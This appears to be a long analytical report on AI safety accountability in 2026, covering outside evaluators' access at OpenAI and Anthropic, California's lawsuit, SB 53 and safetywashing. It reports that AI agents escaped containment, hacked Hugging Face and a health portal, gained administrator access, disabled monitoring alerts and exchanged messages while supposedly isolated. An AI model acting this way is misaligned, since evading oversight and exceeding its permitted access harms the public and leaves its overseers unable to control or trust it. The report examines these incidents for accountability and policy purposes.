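Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Suppose Apollo is assessing whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and an engineer mentions that one of the monitors was switched off for nine days in October. Apollo couldn't publish that unless it confirmed it independently or OpenAI attested to it.

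1. Apollo needs permission to talk to her. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If an engineer who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets to anything of substance.
2. The engineer is on the list and mentions the nine days. Apollo now knows where to look but can't publish what she said.
3. Apollo checks the monitoring records. If they show the gap, it has established the fact independently and no longer needs her account. But its access covers only agreed models and periods, so the October records may be out of reach.
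4. If so, Apollo asks OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off for nine days.
5. OpenAI may agree, in which case Apollo can publish the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
6. OpenAI reads the draft and may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. It may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect their ability to judge the result.

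Depending on what happened at steps 3 and 5, the public could read that monitoring records show a nine-day gap, that OpenAI confirms such a gap, or only that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to its monitoring. The last is much less useful because a reader can't tell whether OpenAI was hiding a failure, protecting a secret or refusing to confirm something untrue.

A good argument for the rule is that an engineer can misremember or repeat a rumour, so a report that relied on one remark might accuse the company unfairly. A formal statement also makes OpenAI responsible for its accuracy and is harder to disown than an anonymous quotation.

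Apollo has to reveal the remark to ask for the attestation. If it has spoken to only a few people about monitoring, managers could easily guess which of them mentioned the nine days. Keeping her name out of the report might not protect her. After the October dismissals, an engineer could reasonably decide to say nothing. METR proposed on 14 October that developers should allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would remove much of the problem if developers also promised to attest or decline without trying to find the source.

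### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Several safety researchers say it didn't. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

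OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing key safety claims.

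Ahmad's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because an evaluator with a vague brief and unrestricted access could easily spend months reading documents and conclude very little. Starting from a definite claim and providing the evidence needed to test it is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by an audit. METR's access to the largest training run goes well beyond anything outsiders could see in a system card. The scale has also increased. The summer pilot took about six person-weeks (two researchers for three weeks), while Apollo's six people will put in roughly 100 if they work full time.

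But an evaluator who tests only agreed claims can miss problems that nobody thought to include. An evaluator who could read Slack and talk openly with staff might well have learned before the July attack about the agents' messages that staff noticed in May, and about the two employees' warnings on monitoring. Under the November terms, Apollo would learn of such things only if people who knew about them were on OpenAI's list, or if the agreed models and dates happened to cover them.

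The point about standards is partly right. The open letter has no official force, and Anthropic also said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know whether it had kept its chief executive's promise. The best evidence of whether it did comes from the evaluators. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo describes its project as a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Both agreed to the terms and have an interest in good relations with OpenAI, so they had little reason to understate their access.

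OpenAI's announcement linked the pilots to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. Mowshowitz says the pilots plausibly meet that commitment but not Altman's 12 September pledge, which the announcement didn't mention. He is glad the pilots are happening at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose such credible partners. OpenAI could still keep Altman's pledge. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the details aren't final.

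METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to the access and transparency that the open letter's signatories asked for, except that it excludes architecture. OpenAI's terms give less access than the signatories wanted and are mixed on transparency. The terms provide a direct route to the board's safety committee but allow broad redactions and no publication about internal-only models. Both companies use several evaluators, as the letter recommends, but both have included one whose independence is doubtful. Protection from retaliation looks weak at both companies. Neither can cut off METR's funding, but either could decline to work with it again, which gives an evaluator hoping for a second, deeper assessment a reason to be tactful in the first.

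As of late November, neither METR's team at Anthropic nor the new pilots at OpenAI appear to have published any findings under these terms. NPR credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of the risks and mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, but doesn't say who wrote the report. The state of evaluation science may limit the first results as much as access does. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the evaluators' methods and their independence. Working inside the companies will help METR and Apollo find records of a model's behaviour, but they will still need to recognise subversion in those records.

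## Safety claims before regulators and courts

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its pilots with outside evaluators, California sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and of misleading the public about how carefully it tested them. If he proves that OpenAI misled the public, the company may have to pay for safety claims that outsiders could not check when it made them.

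### The two legal claims

Neither of the laws Bonta is using was designed for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state only has to show that it was likely to deceive people, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim could succeed even if OpenAI had published nothing about safety.

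The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI's business and the foundation that controls it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI.

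But a court may count each misleading communication as a violation, rather than each incident. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court found OpenAI's statements about its tests misleading and counted them this way, the penalties could be much larger than the cost of the tests.

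### OpenAI's own words as evidence

California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances misled people. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he says the company told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed protections from models during experiments, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

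He argues that OpenAI knew the danger and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The suit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

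Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is the hardest claim to prove, because almost every company wants to grow and an accident doesn't show why managers made their choices. The two employees' warnings about monitoring, and the reported reply that tests had to move fast, would be useful evidence if the state can get the original messages.

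The claims about containment and monitoring are easier to test. OpenAI's agents escaped, and the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. But a failure doesn't make every earlier assurance misleading. OpenAI could argue that it described its precautions accurately and that no reasonable reader would have taken them for a guarantee. Much will depend on its exact words and what its staff knew when it published them. Staff had noticed supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages in May, which could make any later assurance about isolation hard to defend.

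### What the 80 incidents are

The complaint says OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Bonta went a little further in his own statement, calling the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A reader could easily conclude that there had been 80 such attacks.

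OpenAI reported 80 losses of control, but nobody has confirmed that these were 80 separate cyberattacks. The term might cover both an agent that ignores an instruction to stop inside a sealed test and one that breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The total is of little use for judging the danger without a description of each case, and the state says OpenAI has refused to describe them in detail.

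OpenAI said it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

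### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

He has a point about other companies. Anthropic has admitted that its models broke into three organisations during tests. But Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may just be the first developer he has sued over such incidents. The reply also doesn't address the accusation of deception. If every lab knew agents were hard to contain, OpenAI had more reason to be careful in describing its own containment.

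The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief investigators many times without giving them the documents they need to check what it told them.

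A court can order OpenAI to produce those documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process, called discovery, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Musk's lawsuit has already produced Kolter's testimony about delayed releases. But if California and OpenAI settle early, the public may learn much less. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

### How SB 53 turns a safety framework into a duty

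Bonta has to stretch general laws to cover AI testing, but SB 53, the California law whose whistleblower rules applied to some of OpenAI's staff, deals with safety claims directly. Its strictest rules cover "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

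Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic abilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- chooses safeguards and decides whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
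- uses outside evaluators;
- protects the weights of unreleased models;
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets round its oversight.

The words "comply with" make the biggest difference, because a developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it mainly risked embarrassment. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

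SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

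The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and far less for the leading developers. The threat of having to hand over internal documents is probably a stronger deterrent.

The bigger weakness is that companies still write their own frameworks. SB 53 requires a threshold but doesn't say how high it should be, so a developer could set it very high and still comply. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but they have to explain the redactions and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

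Bonta's case would not have been simple under SB 53, because the law's rules concern catastrophic risk and the attack on Hugging Face, as far as anyone knows, fell far below its threshold for a catastrophe. A statement about containing models that can hack might still count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but the state would have to argue for that reading, which it does not have to do under the older laws.

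The legal consequences of a false claim depend heavily on its wording and on who receives it. The statements below are invented.

| Statement | Likely consequence if it is false |
|---|---|
| "Safety is our top priority." | Probably none, because courts tend to treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable person relies on |
| "We run every risky test in a sealed environment and monitor it constantly." | Up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, and possibly a penalty under SB 53 |
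| "We followed our published framework when we released this model." | Up to $1 million under SB 53 for the statement, and up to $1 million more for breaking the framework |
| An answer to a formal request from the European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Required and voluntary checks

A ban on false statements works only if someone can detect the false ones. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028. If developers keep up their 2026 pace, they will have released several generations of models by then.

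California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. A register can help people identify auditors and complain about bad ones, but developers still need a reason to hire one. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, offered a reason by giving developers some protection in injury lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Such protection gives companies an incentive to submit to checks, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

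The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more direct powers. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access. The Commission therefore depends much less on the developer's goodwill than METR or Apollo does.

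But the act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission's powers might not have covered it. SB 53 is weaker in most respects, but it explicitly covers internal use.

The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for outside auditors.

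The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely tells customers that it complies with the accord, a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive. A company that signs and then says nothing more about it runs much less risk.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, is investigating the industry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow says it followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such inquiries can take years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

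Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of concealing ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal warnings. He has since asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If he succeeds, OpenAI would have to accept outside oversight to continue that work, on terms it could not set alone.

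### Will companies promise less?

This liability could lead developers to make vaguer safety claims. A lawyer who reads the California complaint might advise a developer to replace "we monitor every test constantly" with "we use monitoring where appropriate". The second sentence is much harder to prove false, but it tells the public almost nothing. The law on puffery adds to the problem by making the vaguest claims the safest to publish.

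Some evidence suggests that companies are already separating what they are legally required to do from what they say they will do. OpenAI has a narrower policy for complying with California and EU rules, separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In both cases, the compliance document has clearer legal force than the company's better-known framework.

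Companies may also become less willing to admit danger if their warnings are used against them in court. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have sued to restrain five developers. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes the developers' own warnings throughout. One, from the document Anthropic filed to sell shares, says that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

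But silence would also have been risky for Anthropic, because securities law penalises companies that hide important risks from investors. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to publish that warning, however Public Citizen used it. Similarly, a large developer can't avoid liability under SB 53 by having no framework.

Competition explains some of the retreat at least as well as liability does. Anthropic loosened parts of its policy in 2024 and 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It dropped its broader promise to pause just weeks after the law took effect, but the timing alone is weak evidence that concern about liability led to the change, and the reasons Anthropic gave were mainly about competitors.

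OpenAI has also kept publishing unflattering material. About a week after Bonta announced his subpoena, it disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring, when it must have known the state might use this against it. Its public reports are more informative than one would expect from a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits, although Bonta says it was much less forthcoming with his office.

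I think liability will probably make voluntary promises vaguer, and that this is a loss because a sincere company may drop a useful promise it would have kept. But the old promises were often less useful than they looked. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was specific enough to attract researchers but too vague to enforce.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by treating plans differently from statements of fact, as American securities law already does. Since 1995 it has given companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, if they include meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't cover false statements about the present. A similar rule for AI would let a developer say that it aims to monitor every internal agent by next June without fear of a lawsuit if it falls short. A claim that it already monitors every agent would have to be true. The law could also require the developer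 to publish the share of agents it monitors, which would leave its lawyers much less room to be vague.

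## How the safety label affects the wider safety movement

Researchers, funders, campaigners and officials who want to reduce the risks of AI have to decide whether to believe a company's safety claims long before courts and regulators examine them, which usually happens only after something has gone wrong. What companies say about safety influences where these people work, what they fund and which laws they ask for.

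Many people in the AI safety movement have ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying how AI might cause a catastrophe, then joined Anthropic in November 2025. Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*. These ties give the movement expertise and influence but also make it harder for its members to judge the companies impartially.

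### How the label can do harm

*Beware safety-washing*, the 2023 forum post that applied the idea of safetywashing to companies, describes several harms. People lose track of what "safety" means. Some work for or fund companies they would have avoided if they had known more. Others assume that somebody is dealing with the problem and prepare less for it. And a company that already has a reputation for safety gains less by becoming safer.

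Some confusion about what counts as safety work is unavoidable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique and has helped developers control their models. It also made the models much more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. A company can truthfully advertise a job improving this technique as alignment research, but a job seeker can't easily tell whether the work will mainly reduce risk or improve the product.

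A reputation for safety also helps a company hire. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for a very similar job at Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety could become increasingly important in competing for talent. This hiring advantage is good if it goes to the more careful company. But most jobs at any frontier developer help it build more powerful models faster, so the reputation also helps attract people to that work.

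The safety label can attract money in the same way. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Carlsmith thinks the company's early reluctance was genuine, because it took costly steps to hold back, but that the impression of a commitment plausibly helped its credibility with safety-minded people and investors.

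A broken safety promise can damage the credibility of people who had no part in it. After the dispute over OpenAI's compute promise and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause, the next developer to make either promise will probably meet more suspicion, even if it is sincere. Safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI may also find it harder to persuade outsiders that their work is serious.

### Lessons from eggs and coffee

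*Beware safety-washing* suggests using more specific terms, such as "existential safety" for work on preventing human extinction. It also recommends outside reviews, public criticism of misleading claims, and independent standards like Certified Humane, a label for animal products. It warns that companies might game such standards.

The post compares safetywashing with "humanewashing", in which a company puts a picture of a pleasant farm on the packaging instead of improving conditions for the animals. It cites a food marketing firm's survey in which claims about animal welfare and "natural" production made over half of consumers more likely to buy meat, dairy or eggs.

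Independent certification can also go wrong. Fair Trade began as a way to get better terms for farmers in poor countries, but the involvement of major companies seems to have weakened its standards and led to many weaker certification schemes. A company that dislikes a strict scheme can join a looser one, so the strict scheme may have to relax its rules or lose members.

The same could easily happen with AI. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and they can choose among evaluators with different terms of access. If several organisations start certifying AI companies, a developer could pick the most lenient and advertise the result. The Fair Trade experience suggests having as few competing schemes as possible and avoiding standards that companies can negotiate down.

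Karnofsky draws a more hopeful lesson from campaigns for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that campaigners got much further by asking companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs than by trying to persuade individuals to stop eating meat. A few protesters could be enough to get a pledge, because the change was cheap compared with the bad publicity. He estimated compliance at around 50%, maybe more, and said campaigners protested again when companies broke their pledges. He thinks AI companies could likewise adopt many cheap measures that would make everyone safer, but he doesn't think the risk can become low without government policy.

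The comparison with eggs is useful, but eggs are an easier case. An inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage, while outsiders often can't see whether an AI company has kept a promise. The egg campaigners also didn't work for the egg companies, whereas many of the people best able to notice a broken AI safety promise work for the company that made it.

### What safety teams can do from inside

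Karnofsky told Wiblin that a leading developer can reduce risk in three ways. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, such as Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks. It can attract staff by being responsible, which puts pressure on rivals to improve. And it can tell the world what its models do, since it sees how people use them. He acknowledged that he isn't neutral about Anthropic.

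Safety researchers inside a company can also use stronger models and more compute than most outsiders. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially rewritten in August 2024) says this often improves their work. But the public benefits fully only if the company shares the results. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post that advises against these jobs, warns that a binding agreement may bar a researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere.

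Employees can also use public safety commitments to press their employer, and sometimes they cite a rival's commitment. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies then urged their employers not to loosen restrictions on military use. They could point to a competitor that had refused, which is harder for managers to dismiss than a principle.

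### Did safety frameworks improve as they spread?

Safety frameworks are the best test of whether good practices spread between rival companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced both. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now adopted a framework.

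Rivalry is only part of the explanation, because governments also asked for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them, and California has required them from large developers since January 2026. But Anthropic had already shown that the frameworks were practical, so its example may have spread partly through governments. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies can try out policies that regulators later make compulsory.

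Several changes to the twelve frameworks are well documented, though no study seems to have tracked how the contents of all twelve changed. The promise to stop has become weaker. Anthropic added an exception in October 2024 for cases where competitors are careless, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar clauses within six months. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause.

Other parts have become stronger. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and OpenAI has an alignment test that can keep even its own staff from using a model. California's law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to cover risks from internal use.

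Companies now promise more testing and reporting than in 2023, but are less willing to promise to stop. This fits Karnofsky's argument, which is mainly about measures that put little burden on a company. The argument gives much less reason to expect that other companies will copy a measure that puts a heavy burden on them. Carlsmith is similarly wary of hopes that depend on Anthropic doing something that would badly hurt its business.

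### Advice on taking these jobs

80,000 Hours has had to decide whether to encourage people to work at these companies. In its original 2023 review, it said that many roles had high potential for reducing risk. As late as May 2024, its *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards among the advantages.

That August it published a more cautious version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024), explaining that events since the original had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies. The new version changed "many roles" to "some roles" and removed the chance to shape a company's approach from the list of advantages. It says wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It also recommends avoiding most roles outside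 safety, security and governance unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

The 80,000 Hours job board also became stricter. In early 2024 it still listed some non-safety roles at leading developers as good career steps. In July 2024, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve any listing. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work, and it kept those. Its manager argued that stopping rivals from stealing a model is useful even if the company that built it is reckless.

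Critics asked how the job board would know if OpenAI were calling jobs "alignment" work when they did little for safety. The manager suggested two warning signs: a team publishes no relevant safety research within about a year, or its stated goal becomes less focused on safety. These are reasonable tests, but OpenAI's Superalignment team would have passed both. It published experiments within six months of its launch and kept its ambitious goal, while OpenAI's managers were reportedly refusing its requests for compute. An applicant would have learned more by asking the team how often it got the compute it requested.

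The review similarly advises applicants to look for costly investments rather than rely on company statements or the opinions of staff, who tend to believe in the company already. The review also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses in a footnote. Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and his wife owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

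By September 2026 the review was out of date, because it still described the leading companies as they were in summer 2024, before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours had since called AI an "all-hands-on-deck situation" in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) and stopped advertising mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The announcement didn't discuss whether people should work inside or outside the companies. People who move into AI because of this new urgency therefore need a current answer more than applicants did in 2024.

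### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

The letter warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world deliberately slow this research. It doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,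 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and safety staff such as Leike, Evan Hubinger and Saachi Jain. Even so, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, remained anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid attention, but others may have doubted that their managers would approve.

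The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously. Over a thousand employees of rival companies signed it, and a government can't easily dismiss them as people who don't understand the technology. If everyone worried about AI had refused to work for these companies, nobody could have written the letter.

The letter is weaker evidence that insiders restrain their employers. The executives risked little by signing, because it called for government action and didn't require them to change their own plans. OpenAI endorsed the goal as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A letter calling on each developer to give up a planned training run would probably have attracted fewer executives, and would have been better evidence about those who signed.

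The letter also bears on a disagreement about why companies race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that might each prefer to slow down but fear that their rivals won't. Karnofsky had rejected this account a year earlier, telling Wiblin that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. The signatures suggest that more people at Anthropic's competitors would support a joint slowdown than he implied, but they don't show that the developers who matter most would all agree to one.

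### What the disagreement depends on

**Would the work happen elsewhere?** A researcher deciding whether to join a company's safety team should consider who would get the job if she declined. As an invented example, suppose she would do 10 units of useful safety work a year at the company or 5 at a nonprofit, and the next-best candidate would do 8 at the company or 4 at the nonprofit.

| If she takes the company job | Total if she joins | Total if she declines | Effect of joining |
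|---|---|---|---|
| The other candidate takes the nonprofit job | 10 + 4 = 14 | 8 + 5 = 13 | +1 |
| The other candidate leaves the field | 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 | −3 |
| There is no other suitable candidate | 10 | 5 | +5 |

She is better than the other candidate at both jobs, but joining could still reduce the total. The table also leaves out any harm from helping the company build more dangerous models. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It also thinks high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his concerns left the industry, AI progress would slow only slightly, and the companies would lose the people working hardest on safety.

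If outside evaluators gain more access to AI companies, researchers will have less reason to join one just to see what it is doing. METR's staff can now study Anthropic's internal practices while working for a nonprofit, and OpenAI is letting outsiders examine parts of its training.

Employees sometimes change AI companies' decisions. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI employees' concerns about the company's political activities led to meaningful clarifications and commitments. The clearest case is from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and got Altman reinstated within days. Employees were powerful because most of them acted together, but they used that power to overrule the board whose job was to protect the company's mission. They have had less success on safety. The Superalignment team couldn't get its compute, and executives reportedly put the release schedule ahead of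 two employees' warnings about monitoring.

The safety label does little harm if the public already treats safety claims as advertising. There seems to be no survey of how far the public believes AI companies' specific safety claims, but the survey about food suggests that vague, reassuring labels can influence people. Some well-informed AI researchers took jobs at Anthropic partly because they believed its promise to pause was binding, and the general public is probably not much harder to convince.

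People can also lend a company credibility without meaning to. When Carlsmith, a prominent expert on AI risk, joined Anthropic, he published a long explanation, partly so that nobody would take the move as a general endorsement. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and he doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan for preventing this. But more people will hear that he joined than will read his reservations.

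Complete distrust of safety claims would undermine Karnofsky's hope that companies will compete to be responsible, because that competition depends on applicants, customers and officials noticing which company is more responsible. If they dismissed every claim equally, a careful developer would get no credit for its extra work. A useful survey would compare people's reactions to a vague assurance, a specific promise and a promise that an outsider confirmed the company had kept. If all three raised trust by the same amount, companies would have little commercial reason to offer more than the vague assurance.
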